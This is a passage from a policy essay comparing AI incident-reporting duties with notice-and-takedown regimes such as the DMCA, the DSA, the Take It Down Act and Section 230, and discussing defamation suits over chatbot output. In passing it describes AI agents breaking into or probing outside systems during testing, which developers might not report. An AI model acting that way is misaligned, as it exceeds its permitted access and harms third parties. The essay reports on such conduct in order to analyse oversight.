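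The chance of discovery in California may be lower than 20%. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 has no systematic way to verify compliance. Enforcement depends on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

The chance of a penalty is lower still, because a developer can argue that the event was not reportable. Companies in other industries have used such arguments. Some state laws on data breaches exempted encrypted data, and Kesari's study, which Wei and Heim cite, found that companies then failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. Carmakers under investigation by NHTSA denied that defects existed, and one later recalled cars for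 the very fault it had denied. SB 53 does not define "loss of control", so developers could similarly argue that an event falls outside the term.

The calculation leaves out the scandal that follows if a company is caught hiding something, which can cost far more than the fine. In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging. The company later paid a civil penalty of $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000 for submitting a false report.

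Those sums were small for a company of Cruise's size. Cruise suffered more when California suspended its permits for driverless cars three weeks after the crash, partly because the company had misrepresented safety information. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The concealment contributed to this outcome because Cruise lost the trust of the agencies that decided whether it could operate, though the crash itself had also raised doubts about the cars' safety.

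California has no comparable power over model developers, because they don't need a state permit to offer an AI model. The European Commission's power to restrict or recall a model comes closer. Cruise's incident was also much more likely to be discovered, because the crash happened on a city street, with emergency crews at the scene and video from the car. If an AI agent breaks into a system during an internal test, the only evidence may be in the developer's records and in logs that the victim never reads.

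Developers are more likely to be open when another party can expose them. In November 2026 Trajectory Labs, the testing firm whose agents had probed Epoch AI's website, published a detailed account of its own failures on the same day as Epoch's report. In *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, Neely (2026) argues that the organisations were open because each was certain the other would publish. That is plausible for Trajectory, though Neely concedes that two reports are weak evidence for a general rule. The same pressure would not exist if the victim were unaware of the incident.

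### Reporting to learn and reporting to punish

Larger fines would make failing to report more expensive, but they could also make reports less useful. Wei and Heim distinguish two purposes of a reporting system: learning, which helps developers and others prevent future incidents, and accountability, which holds companies responsible for past ones through penalties or corrective action.

One reporting system rarely serves both learning and accountability because they call for different designs. Learning requires many reports, including reports of near misses, from people willing to describe their own mistakes. Systems for learning are usually voluntary and confidential, and they work best under an agency that cannot punish anyone. Accountability requires a legal duty to report, the company's name, and an authority with the power to act. If a regulator fines people for incidents they report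 voluntarily, they will stop reporting them. Wei and Heim therefore suggest that the two goals may require separate systems.

The American aviation scheme that NASA runs is the standard example of a reporting system designed for learning. Wei and Heim attribute its success to the protections for reporters and to the regulator involving the industry early in the design. People have submitted more than two million reports to the scheme, but this count does not show what share of mistakes they report. The 91% figure for wildlife does not show this either, because it comes from different reporting systems and concerns events for which pilots are rarely to blame.

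The scheme also depends on conditions that the AI industry lacks. It collects reports from individual pilots and controllers across a large industry, so removing names hides who made a mistake. There are so few frontier AI developers that a detailed account of an incident would often identify the company. Several other aviation programmes rely on labour unions, which barely exist in the AI industry. Protection alone may also not be enough. Few railway companies joined the copy of the scheme, and some of those left because they thought it ineffective.

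The new AI laws awkwardly mix two purposes, learning from incidents and enforcing the law. The EU asks for a root cause analysis, which other developers would most want to learn from, but it must go to the office that can investigate and fine the developer. Illinois sends reports directly to the attorney general, who enforces the law. California's emergency services office cannot fine anyone, which makes it a better recipient for candid reports, but the state asks for only a short statement.

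The voluntary federal practices published in October are closer to the aviation model. They create channels for sharing incidents and near misses with several agencies, including the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which sets standards but does not regulate developers. But a White House task force said that month that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents, and companies may hesitate to treat the channels as voluntary when the government has also ordered them to disclose.

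A reporting duty can still produce useful information if the law punishes failing to report an incident more severely than the incident itself. A developer that reports promptly would then have much less to fear than one that hides the same facts, though this would not make people as candid as NASA's promise does.

### What protects a company that reports

Confidentiality is the most common protection, and both the EU and California offer it. It keeps a report from journalists and competitors, but does much less to protect a company from plaintiffs and prosecutors, who worry its lawyers most. Hoefer observes that a candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would help the case against the company. California's exemption from its public records law stops members of the public from requesting the report, but does not by itself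 stop a court from ordering the developer to produce the same facts.

The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing is similarly limited, because it covers the act of filing but not the facts in the report. A developer might therefore file on time but reveal as little as possible.

India's proposed database would avoid this problem by imposing no penalties, but it would also give companies no reason to report. A pilot who reports a mistake to NASA gains some protection from a regulator that could otherwise punish it. A company that has no duty to report and faces no penalty gains nothing comparable by reporting. The Indian design is better suited to near misses than to deaths, because the public has a stronger claim to an answer when someone dies.

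GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours for candid, early reports. These would protect a developer for what it tells the authority, unlike safe harbours that grant immunity for acting on takedown notices. A sensible version would stop the regulator from using the report itself to fine the developer, but injured people could still sue and prosecutors could still prove the facts from other evidence. It should exclude reports filed only after a journalist has called. It should also exclude deliberate misconduct, since otherwise a company could knowingly cause harm and then protect itself by reporting it.

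### Employees who speak up

Whistleblowers make it harder for a developer to keep an incident secret. They would have been particularly useful in the illustration, where nobody outside the company knew about the incident. But employees, like the company, have to weigh what they could lose by reporting, which includes their jobs and often a large amount of company stock.

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) report in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down after press coverage, and that the law would have offered little help. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, but many of the dangers that worry AI researchers are not illegal, so an employee who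 warned about them could be unprotected.

The gap matters for incident reporting because the legal definitions are narrow. An OpenAI engineer who had told California about the Hugging Face breach would have been reporting an event that, in the state's view, the company had no duty to report. Whistleblower rules should therefore protect people who report an incident they reasonably believe is dangerous, even if it turns out not to meet the statutory definition.

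SB 53 includes whistleblower protections, and the text on CounselStack exempts employees' reports from the public records law, as it does the companies' own. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which employees qualify. Anyone at a developer may come across an incident, including a contractor who reads test logs or a support worker who answers complaints. If the law protects only some of them, the person who finds the evidence may have to pass it to a colleague and hope that the colleague reports it.

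## How notice and takedown works, and how it differs from incident reporting

A developer that reports an AI incident gets little in return, and the report may help the people who sue it. By contrast, when an online platform deletes a pirated song after a complaint, the song's owner can no longer claim damages from it. US copyright law has offered platforms this protection in exchange for deletion since 1998, and the EU uses a version of the exchange for all kinds of illegal content. The newest American law, which covers intimate images, mostly drops the exchange and orders platforms to delete the images.

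### Copyright: protection in return for removal

Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) shields four kinds of online service from paying for their users' copyright infringement. Section 512(c) covers services that store material for users, such as forums and video sites. Suppose a forum user posts a photograph without the photographer's permission. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* describes what happens next:

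1. The photographer sends a notice to the forum's registered agent. It identifies the photograph and the page it is on, gives contact details and a signature, and states a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The photographer also declares, under penalty of perjury, that they own the copyright or act for the owner.
2. The forum must act "expeditiously" to remove or block the photograph. The law sets no number of hours, but large services generally have to move faster than small ones.
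3. The forum promptly tells the user who posted it.
4. The user may send a counter-notice, declaring under penalty of perjury a good-faith belief that the removal was a mistake. The user must give a name, address and phone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court.
5. The forum restores the photograph 10 to 14 business days later, unless the photographer has told it that they have sued the user.

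In a takedown notice, the threat of perjury applies only to the sender's claim to own the work or to represent the owner. A photographer who wrongly calls a lawful parody an infringement therefore does not commit perjury. But anyone who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing can owe damages and legal fees to the user and the platform.

If the forum cooperates, it owes no damages for what its user did, although a court can still order it to block the photograph or close the user's account. The forum must also have a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts. It does not have to search for infringement, but if it becomes aware of an obvious case, it must act even without a notice. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* calls this arrangement a "grand bargain" between the creative industries and internet companies.

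Platforms don't have to act on a takedown notice, and the Copyright Office describes responding to one as "always voluntary". If a forum ignores a notice about a photograph that a user posted, it pays no fine, but it loses its protection from liability for that photograph. The photographer can then sue, but must still prove that the forum is legally responsible for its user's infringement.

Section 512 does little to help most people harmed by an AI output. Only the copyright owner or their agent can send a notice, and the copyright in a photograph normally belongs to whoever took it, not to the person in it. A notice also covers only particular copies, so if another user posts the same photograph later, the photographer generally has to send another notice.

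### The EU adds duties to the immunity

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers illegal content in general. Under Article 6, a hosting service is not liable for what a user stores on it as long as it does not know the material is illegal. Once it knows, it must quickly remove or block the material to keep this immunity (Council of the European Union, 2022).

Hosts often learn of illegal material from a notice, and Article 16 requires them to give everyone an easy electronic way to send one. The form must let senders explain why the material is illegal, give its exact location, and confirm that they are acting in good faith. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent host could recognise the illegality "without a detailed legal examination".

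This matters in cases like the schoolteacher's, where a chatbot invented a fraud conviction. If someone posts the chatbot's answer on a forum, a notice with only the words "this is false" may leave the forum unable to judge. A notice with a certificate from the criminal records office is much more likely to give the forum knowledge, after which it must remove the post or risk liability.

The host must decide on each notice in a timely and objective way and tell the sender the result. If it removes a post or restricts its visibility, Article 17 requires it to tell the user which facts and which legal or contractual ground it relied on, whether software made the decision, and how to challenge it. Online platforms, except small ones, must then keep a free internal appeal open for at least six months, and qualified staff must supervise the appeal decisions. The user can then go to an independent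 dispute body, which normally has 90 days to decide but cannot bind either side.

People whose complaints the platform rejected can use the same appeals. Under the DMCA, a copyright owner whose notice fails has to go to court.

The DSA also gives priority to notices from "trusted flaggers", organisations with recognised expertise in a type of illegal content. According to Agence Europe's *European Commission seeks contributions on draft guidelines on trusted flaggers under DSA*, platforms must still check whether the material is illegal, and a flagger that abuses its status can lose it.

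Keller and Barata, in *Digital Services Act (DSA)*, describe the law as providing "both immunities and obligations". The two are separate, so a host that promptly deletes an illegal post but never tells the user why keeps its immunity for the post, but authorities can fine it for breaking Article 17.

Article 8 forbids any general obligation on hosts to monitor what users store. Under Article 7, hosts do not lose their immunity merely because they search for illegal material voluntarily and in good faith. But a host that finds such material then knows about it and has to act, which gives it a reason not to look. Developers have some of the same reasons not to look for incidents if their reporting period starts at discovery.

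### The Take It Down Act orders removal

Since May 2026, the U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) has given people in the United States a federal right to have a platform remove an intimate image of them that was published without their consent. They can seldom use copyright law to do this. The removal request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement of the good-faith belief that it is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to remove "known identical copies".

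The takedown duty covers AI fakes that a reasonable person could not tell from real pictures. But an image generator can easily produce a second fake with a slightly different pose, and the victim has to file another request for it because it is not an identical copy.

The Act applies to websites and apps that mainly host users' content or regularly publish non-consensual intimate images. It excludes email and internet access providers. It provides no counter-notice process and does not require people who send takedown notices to swear to anything under penalty of perjury. Platforms are protected from lawsuits over removing an image if they act in good faith on facts that make it apparent the image was published unlawfully, even if it turns out to be lawful.

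*A Takedown of the Take It Down Act* (2025), on Eric Goldman's law blog, pointed out that the right to removal may also extend further than the crime the same Act created. The criminal ban excludes images that are a matter of public concern and nudity that an adult voluntarily exposed in public, but the removal provision contains neither exclusion. Read literally, it would let someone who protested naked in a city square demand that a social network delete a news photograph of the protest.

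The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty. On 19 May 2026, the day platforms had to comply, the FTC (2026) opened a website for complaints. It had already reminded 15 companies of the deadline in writing, including Meta, TikTok and X. Within days it warned 12 "nudify" services, which turn ordinary photographs into sexualised ones, that they appeared to be breaking the law by offering no way to request removal. The FTC said this warning was not a formal finding. In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explained how victims could complain about a platform that had missed the 48-hour deadline.

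The maximum penalty is $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, a platform that ignores 19 requests could owe more than $1 million, the most California can demand from a developer for failing to report a catastrophe.

### Section 230 protects platforms that remove nothing

American law does not require platforms to remove most other harmful posts. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for what their users post, even if the platforms know about a post and leave it up. According to *Platform Responsibility in the European Union*, the main exceptions are federal criminal law and certain claims about intellectual property and sex trafficking. EU law has instead made a host's immunity depend on what it knows.

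The leading case shows how much this can harm a victim. In 1995 an anonymous user of America Online posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's phone number on them. Zeran, who had nothing to do with the shirts, received a stream of abusive calls and complained to the company repeatedly. In 1997 a federal appeals court held that section 230 barred his lawsuit. The judges reasoned that if platforms became liable once they received a complaint, they would tend to delete whatever anyone complained about.

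The schoolteacher would be in a similar position. An American forum could read proof that the fraud conviction was invented and still leave the post up, and the teacher could sue only the user who posted it. (Whether section 230 also protects the developer whose model invented the conviction is a separate question.)

Neither American nor EU takedown rules would clearly require the forum to delete the post about warfarin. The advice is dangerous, but it doesn't infringe copyright or contain an intimate image, and a user's honest mistake about a drug is not usually illegal content under the DSA.

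### Removal and reporting compared

The table sets the three removal laws beside the AI incident reporting duties in the EU and the American states.

| | Copyright: section 512(c) | EU: DSA | Take It Down Act | AI incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts it | The copyright owner | Anyone | The person in the image | The developer |
| What it concerns | Particular copies of a work | Particular illegal items | An intimate image and known identical copies | A failure and the harm or danger it caused |
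| Who receives the information | The platform | The platform | The platform, then the FTC if the platform fails to act | A public authority |
| What compliance earns | Immunity from damages | Immunity for the item | No penalty, and protection for good-faith removal | No penalty for silence, but no immunity for the harm |
| What failure costs | The immunity | The immunity, and possibly fines | Up to $53,088 per violation | Fines, from $1 million in California to 3% of turnover in the EU |
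| Which error it encourages | Removing lawful material | Removing lawful material, though users can appeal | Removing lawful material | Not looking, or not reporting |

Someone outside the platform starts a takedown, usually because they have seen the material and can say where it is. The platform only needs to know which file to delete, not who made it or why. An incident report has to come from the developer, because outsiders often can't see that its model failed. Along with a copy of the bad output, the authority needs an explanation of what caused it and an estimate of how many other people may have received it.

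The recipients also have different powers. A platform that receives a notice can solve the immediate problem itself by deleting the file. An authority that receives an incident report cannot fix the model, but it can compare the report with others and investigate the developer.

The main difference is that a company that meets the conditions of a safe harbour does not have to pay for a user's wrongdoing, whereas a developer that reports an incident as required gets no immunity for it. In the invented case of the care home in Lyon, even if the developer filed every report on time, the dead resident's family could still sue it. The AI Office could also fine the developer if the reports revealed that it had neglected its other duties under the AI Act.

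That difference would remain even if incident laws required deletion as well as a report. The Take It Down Act itself requires platforms to remove intimate images, so a platform that leaves one up breaks the law even if the victim could never have won damages from the platform.

A copyright platform has a strong financial reason to believe whoever complains. Suppose a forum thinks that a notice has only a 1% chance of being justified, but that a justified one would cost it $30,000 in court. Keeping the post then has an expected cost of $300, which is far more than a single post earns almost any forum. Deleting it costs almost nothing, because the DMCA also protects platforms from users who complain about good-faith removals. (The figures are invented, but the answer would be the same over a wide range.)

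AI developers face the opposite temptation, to avoid reporting incidents or looking for them. Stricter fines would reduce that temptation, but they could also lead to a large number of unusable reports, as has already happened under American law on child sexual abuse material.

### How often platforms remove the wrong thing

The largest body of evidence on mistaken notices comes from copyright. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Urban, Karaganis and Schofield examined a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all of them to Google's search engine. In 4.2% of the sample, the material targeted for removal plainly did not match the work named in the request. At that rate, the full set would contain about 4.5 million such mistakes. The researchers also had clear questions about the validity of 28.4% of the sampled requests, for example because the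 use might have been lawful.

These figures count doubtful requests, not wrongful removals, because Google rejects some requests and the researchers could not settle every legal question from the paperwork. The figures are also more than a decade old and mostly concern automated notices from large rights holders. Platforms told the same researchers that users rarely sent counter-notices, so counter-notices probably corrected few mistakes.

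Some senders know that their notices are false. In 2026 the trade publication Press Gazette investigated Clickout Media, a company that bought news sites and filled them with gambling links. Within days, Google removed the article from its search results after an anonymous sender alleged that it copied an article in The Verge word for word. The two articles had almost nothing in common. Google restored the Press Gazette article by 31 March, but probably after most people would have looked for it, according to Techdirt's *Someone Filed a Bogus DMCA Notice to Kill a Story*. Nobody has established who sent the complaint.

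Techdirt concludes that weakening section 230 would give the same power to anyone who wanted to suppress other kinds of speech. The risk is serious for accusations of defamation, which a platform often cannot check. It is smaller for intimate images, because a moderator can see what an image shows, although not whether the person in it consented.

Victims reply that a slow and careful process can be worthless to them, because an intimate image can spread to dozens of sites in an afternoon and a court can't undo that later. The FTC says the Take It Down Act is meant to let people get such images removed "quickly and easily". The Act's 48-hour deadline is easy to defend because losing a lawful photograph for a week is usually less damaging than having an intimate image online for a week. A platform can restore a photograph it deleted by mistake, although the delay still matters, as it did to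 Press Gazette.

The lack of an appeal is harder to defend, because an appeal after removal would not slow the removal down. But copying the DMCA's counter-notice would be a mistake, because it would let an abusive former partner have the image restored within three weeks unless the victim filed a federal lawsuit. An appeal modeled on the DSA's, in which trained staff reconsider the decision while the image stays down, would correct errors without forcing victims into court.

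### Child sexual abuse material: a duty to report what is found

American law already requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material that they learn of on their services. They must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit clearing house that passes reports to the police. They must then preserve the material for a year as evidence. A very large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first violation and up to $1 million for later ones.

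The law combines features of notice and takedown with features of incident reporting. As in a takedown system, each report concerns particular material and often a particular user. As with incident reporting, the provider must report to an outside body, and it cannot avoid this duty by giving up a safe harbour. The law also protects providers from most lawsuits over reporting or preserving the material, with exceptions for intentional misconduct, malice and recklessness. GovAI wants similar protection for candid incident reports, but the law gives the company no general immunity for harm its own product caused.

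AI developers' use of this system has grown very fast. OpenAI sent NCMEC 947 reports in the first half of 2024 and 75,027 in the first half of 2025, about 79 times as many. This does not measure how much abuse increased, because ChatGPT had gained many users, more of OpenAI's products accepted images, and the company had expanded its capacity to review them. The reports cover both material that users upload and attempts to generate it, so many of them concern a user's conduct rather than a failure of the model.

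A reporting system that rewards volume can draw many reports that no one can act on, as Amazon's reports to NCMEC show. NCMEC received more than a million AI-related reports in 2025, the vast majority of them from Amazon, Bloomberg reported in January 2026. Amazon had found the suspected material in data it collected to train AI models, but did not tell NCMEC where the material came from, so NCMEC could not act on the reports. Amazon said it had deliberately set its scanning threshold to catch too much, which produced many false positives. Such a threshold is reasonable for keeping abuse material out of a model but poorly suited to producing leads for the police. An AI incident authority would have the same trouble if developers forwarded every automated alert without the facts needed to investigate it.

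Providers must report the abuse material they find but do not have to search for it, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government compels a company to search its users' files, a court may treat the company as an agent of the state and exclude evidence that it gathered without a warrant. In Techdirt's *The Trump FTC’s War On Porn Just Ensured That Accused CSAM Offenders* (2025), Riana Pfefferkorn argues that an FTC settlement with a large content platform endangered prosecutions for this reason.

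A duty on AI developers to monitor for incidents could face the same objection if it covered users' private conversations, not just the company's own tests, and the police used what the company found against those users.

### Article 18 and threats to life

Article 18 of the EU's DSA imposes a broader duty of this kind. If a hosting service becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed, is committing or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety, it must "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities and give them all the relevant information it has. The report goes to the country where the crime, the suspect or the victim is. If the service cannot tell which country that is, it must report to its own country's police, to Europol, or to both.

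Article 18 applies earlier than most AI incident laws because a suspicion is enough and nobody needs to have been hurt. But it covers crimes, not product failures. The warfarin answer put a patient in hospital without anyone committing an obvious crime, so Article 18 would not apply. The Hugging Face break-in would have been a crime if a person had done it, but it threatened nobody's life, so Article 18 would not apply to it either. Both events could still matter a great deal to a regulator of AI models.

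Hosts still lack clear guidance on what Article 18 covers. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the Commission asked interested parties which offences fell within it and how hosts should work out which country to notify, according to its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026). These basic questions were still open nearly two years after the duty began to apply. The Commission's AI Office could avoid some of this trouble by publishing worked examples of reportable model incidents before many reports arrive.

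It is also uncertain which AI services must comply with Article 18, which applies only to hosts. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that ChatGPT is a host because it is a hybrid of a search engine and an online platform. The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, according to GDPRLocal's *ChatGPT, Reddit, and Roblox Designated Under the DSA* (2026). This does not settle whether ChatGPT is a host, since Lorente and Gardhouse had to argue separately that search engines count as hosts. According to its *EU Digital Services Act*, OpenAI already offers a form for reporting illegal content under Article 16, which also applies only to hosts.

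Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks* argues that chatbots fall outside the DSA's strongest rules, which cover only services that spread information to the public, and proposes a new legal category for them. Article 18 does not have that limit, so a chatbot company that stores its users' conversations and counts as a host must report a user who appears to be planning a murder, even though nobody else can read the conversation.

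Suppose a user plans an attack with a chatbot's help, and the developer's staff read the conversation before anything happens. Article 18 would require them to alert the police to the user at once. The AI Act would not yet require a report about the model, because its definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. If the attack went ahead and someone died, the developer would probably also have to send the AI Office a report on the model and why its safeguards had not stopped the conversation.

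## Whether a takedown safe harbour can fit model developers

A forum can delete the post that repeats the chatbot's invented story about the schoolteacher's fraud conviction, but the chatbot can still tell the story to the next person who asks. A developer that fears lawsuits over such answers might want the bargain that copyright law offers platforms, in which a company that acts on complaints owes no damages. The argument that this bargain cannot work for developers has four premises:

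1. Safe harbours protect companies that store or pass on other people's material.
2. A model's output comes from the developer's own system.
3. A valid takedown notice identifies an item and its location.
4. A generated answer may have no location, and the next answer may differ.

If premises 1 and 2 are true, existing safe harbours do not protect developers. If premises 3 and 4 are also true, even a new law that copied the takedown procedure would require developers to do something they mostly can't. The argument holds for most answers that a model composes itself, but every premise has exceptions.

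### Other people's material

Lee, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) argue in *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* that none of section 512's four safe harbours is likely to cover generative AI in most cases. The safe harbour for network carriers requires them to pass material on unmodified, whereas a generative model is useful because it modifies and combines what it has learned. The safe harbour for caches covers temporary copies of what other people put online. Hosts are protected for what users tell them to store, but a developer chooses its training data long before it has any users. Search engines are protected for links, but a model that reproduces a passage contains it rather than linking to it.

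AI companies do handle some material that belongs to other people. Lee and colleagues mention stored prompts, data that customers upload to customise a model, and plugins that search the web and return links. *Foundation Models and Fair Use* (Henderson, Li and colleagues, 2023) points out that a website hosting models uploaded by its users has a better claim to protection than a company hosting its own. If a user publishes a conversation on the developer's website, the developer is arguably a host of that page. It could then have a safe harbour for storing the model's answer but not for generating it.

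Today's takedown safe harbours protect companies that host other people's words, but a legislature could create one that protects companies for their own. Defamation law already does this to a limited extent. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia case about a false ChatGPT answer, the plaintiff could not get punitive damages because he had never asked for a retraction, according to *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog. However, the usual reason for protecting a host is that it neither wrote the post nor could have checked every one. A developer can't check every answer either, but it built and tested the system that produces them.

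### Whose words are they?

A Munich court gave the clearest answer so far on 28 May 2026, when it held Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The summaries had wrongly linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, and the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, describes the falsehood as ordinary but the theory of liability as highly unusual.

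A German court ruled that Google could not rely on the Digital Services Act's protection for hosts or on the usual takedown procedure for search engines, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). None of the linked web pages connected the publishers to the dubious companies in the summary. The court also reasoned that the publishers would have no effective remedy if Google were liable only for obvious violations, because they could not sue websites that had never made the claims. The injunction is temporary and not yet final, and Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW.

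The best objection is that the user also shapes the output. OpenAI argued in *Walters* that ChatGPT was "a private drafting tool" and that OpenAI's terms made users responsible for what they produced, according to Knowing Machines' *Walters v. OpenAI*. American Action Forum's *Section 230 in the Era of Generative AI* observes that the training data, the model's design and the prompt all affect the output, which makes it unclear who created it.

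This objection is strong when the user supplies the false claim, for example by requesting a news story in which a named neighbour goes to prison for fraud. It is weak if the user asks only who the neighbour is and the model adds a made-up conviction. Leading questions are harder. A user who asks *why* the neighbour went to prison has supplied the accusation, but the model may supply a court, a date and a sentence that make it believable. A sensible rule would depend on whether the user or the model contributed the harmful part. When people ask a chatbot a question to learn something, that will usually be the model.

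Developers can also argue that a model only remixes other people's writing. Daily Journal's *Defamation by chatbot* replies that generative AI is valuable because it creates new content, and that a chatbot that only copied websites would add nothing to a search engine. The remix argument is stronger when a model accurately summarises a false newspaper article, but it does not help when the model reports a criminal conviction that appears in no source.

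### A notice about answers that do not exist yet

Lee and colleagues call a copyright notice to a host a "roadmap", whereas a notice to a generative AI system is "a notice against future generations". Those future outputs may differ from one another and resemble the protected work in different ways. They therefore expect copyright owners to name works instead of outputs, and perhaps to hand over whole catalogues, as owners do with YouTube's matching system. The developer would have to recognise anything substantially similar whenever the model produced it.

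A developer can delete some outputs, such as a user's past conversations that it stores or shared pages that it hosts. But deleting them does little to change what the model generates later. In the Munich case, the false texts had already disappeared, yet the court still found a risk of repetition because nothing stopped Google's system from generating them again.

The Munich injunction is also the best evidence against the third premise, because it shows that a legal order can work without specifying a web address. It prohibits certain claims about the publishers, whatever words Google's system uses and wherever they appear.

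The remaining difficulty is knowing whether the developer has complied. Anyone can check that a forum post is gone, but a developer can only test its model by questioning it repeatedly. Suppose the model repeats the false claim once in every 1,000 answers. A test of 100 questions would miss the problem about 90% of the time. The developer would need about 3,000 answers without the claim to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000, and that result would apply only to the kinds of question it had tried.

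### What a filter would do with the fraud claim

Suppose a schoolteacher named Ruth Calloway notifies a developer that its chatbot produces the sentence "Ruth Calloway was convicted of fraud in 2019", and attaches a certificate showing that she has no criminal record. The developer could block that exact sentence or every answer that contains her name.

| Possible answer | True or false | Exact-text filter | Block on the name |
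|---|---|---|---|
| "Ruth Calloway was convicted of fraud in 2019." | False | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| "In 2019 a court found Ruth Calloway guilty of fraud." | False | Misses it | Blocks it |
| "Yes, she stole from a school trip fund." | False | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Ruth Calloway has no criminal record." | True | Allows it | Wrongly blocks it |
| "It is untrue that Ruth Calloway was convicted of fraud in 2019." | True | Wrongly blocks it | Wrongly blocks it |
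| "Ruth Calloway, a builder in Ohio, went to prison for fraud." | True, of someone else | Allows it | Wrongly blocks it |

The exact-text filter misses every paraphrase and translation, and it blocks the sentence that would clear Calloway. Blocking her name stops more of the false answers, but it also removes everything true about her and everyone who shares her name. It still misses an answer that calls her "she" because the user's question already named her.

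Real filters have the same weakness. GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant, can check its suggestions against public code in stretches of about 150 characters. Lee and colleagues note that a match of 149 characters would get through.

A better filter would use a second model to judge whether an answer accuses this particular Ruth Calloway of a crime. Suppose 10,000 answers mention the name in a year and 50 of them repeat the lie. If the filter catches 90% of the false answers and wrongly stops 2% of the rest, it blocks 45 false answers and 199 harmless ones. About four in five of the blocked answers would be harmless, even though the filter is fairly accurate, because the lie is so rare. (The figures are invented.)

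The task is harder still when an accusation is partly true. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) accused Sergii Grybniak of selling crypto tokens fraudulently. A court found that the sale broke registration rules but never ruled that Grybniak had committed fraud, and the case settled without an admission. Grybniak is now suing Google and X, alleging that AI answers attributed a fraud finding to a court and continued to do so after complaints to both companies. According to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), one sample answer described the SEC's view correctly but apparently misstated the court's. A filter that removed every answer containing both "Grybniak" and "fraud" would also remove accurate descriptions of the SEC's case.

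### Section 230 and AI output in late 2026

Section 230 covers only information that other people provide, so it does not protect a developer if a chatbot's answer counts as the developer's own. Lower courts have reached varying conclusions about generative AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, but several of the cases were not about chatbot answers.

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), a federal court in California held that X did not lose its section 230 protection by using generative AI to moderate posts. But in March 2026 the same court rejected Meta's section 230 defence in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent stock advertisements, because Meta's AI tools had allegedly helped to write the advertisements. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), a post on Eric Goldman's blog, reported that the court later dismissed the case under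 federal securities law.

Courts seem to be growing more reluctant to apply section 230 to generative AI at the start of a case, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that section 230 is a defence against liability, not an immunity from being sued. Techdirt's *Section 230 stories* criticises the ruling on the grounds that the law's main value was ending weak cases early. A developer with a good section 230 defence may now have to pay for more of a lawsuit before it wins.

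It isn't settled whether section 230 covers a chatbot's invented accusation. The reasoning in *Bouck* suggests that it doesn't, since a model that makes up a conviction contributes more to the content than one that polishes an advertiser's text.

### Defamation cases turn on what the developer knew

By June 2026 The Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog, had counted nine American lawsuits over allegedly defamatory AI output. OpenAI won one such case, *Walters*, in May 2025. ChatGPT had generated text for a journalist saying that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The journalist knew that ChatGPT produced false statements, had seen its warnings, and found within 90 minutes that the story was false.

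The court gave three independent reasons for its decision: a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the answer as fact, Walters had not shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he admitted he had suffered no actual damage. The court also rejected the argument that releasing a model known to make mistakes is negligent in itself. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, thinks a similar claim might also fail in England, where a claimant must show serious harm to reputation. Since answers vary between users, it can be hard to show how many people saw the false one.

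*Walters* is a weak guide to cases where readers believed the answer. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, sued Google in March 2025 after customers cancelled contracts. Some said they had seen in Google searches that the company had settled a lawsuit brought by the state's attorney general. No such lawsuit existed, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*.

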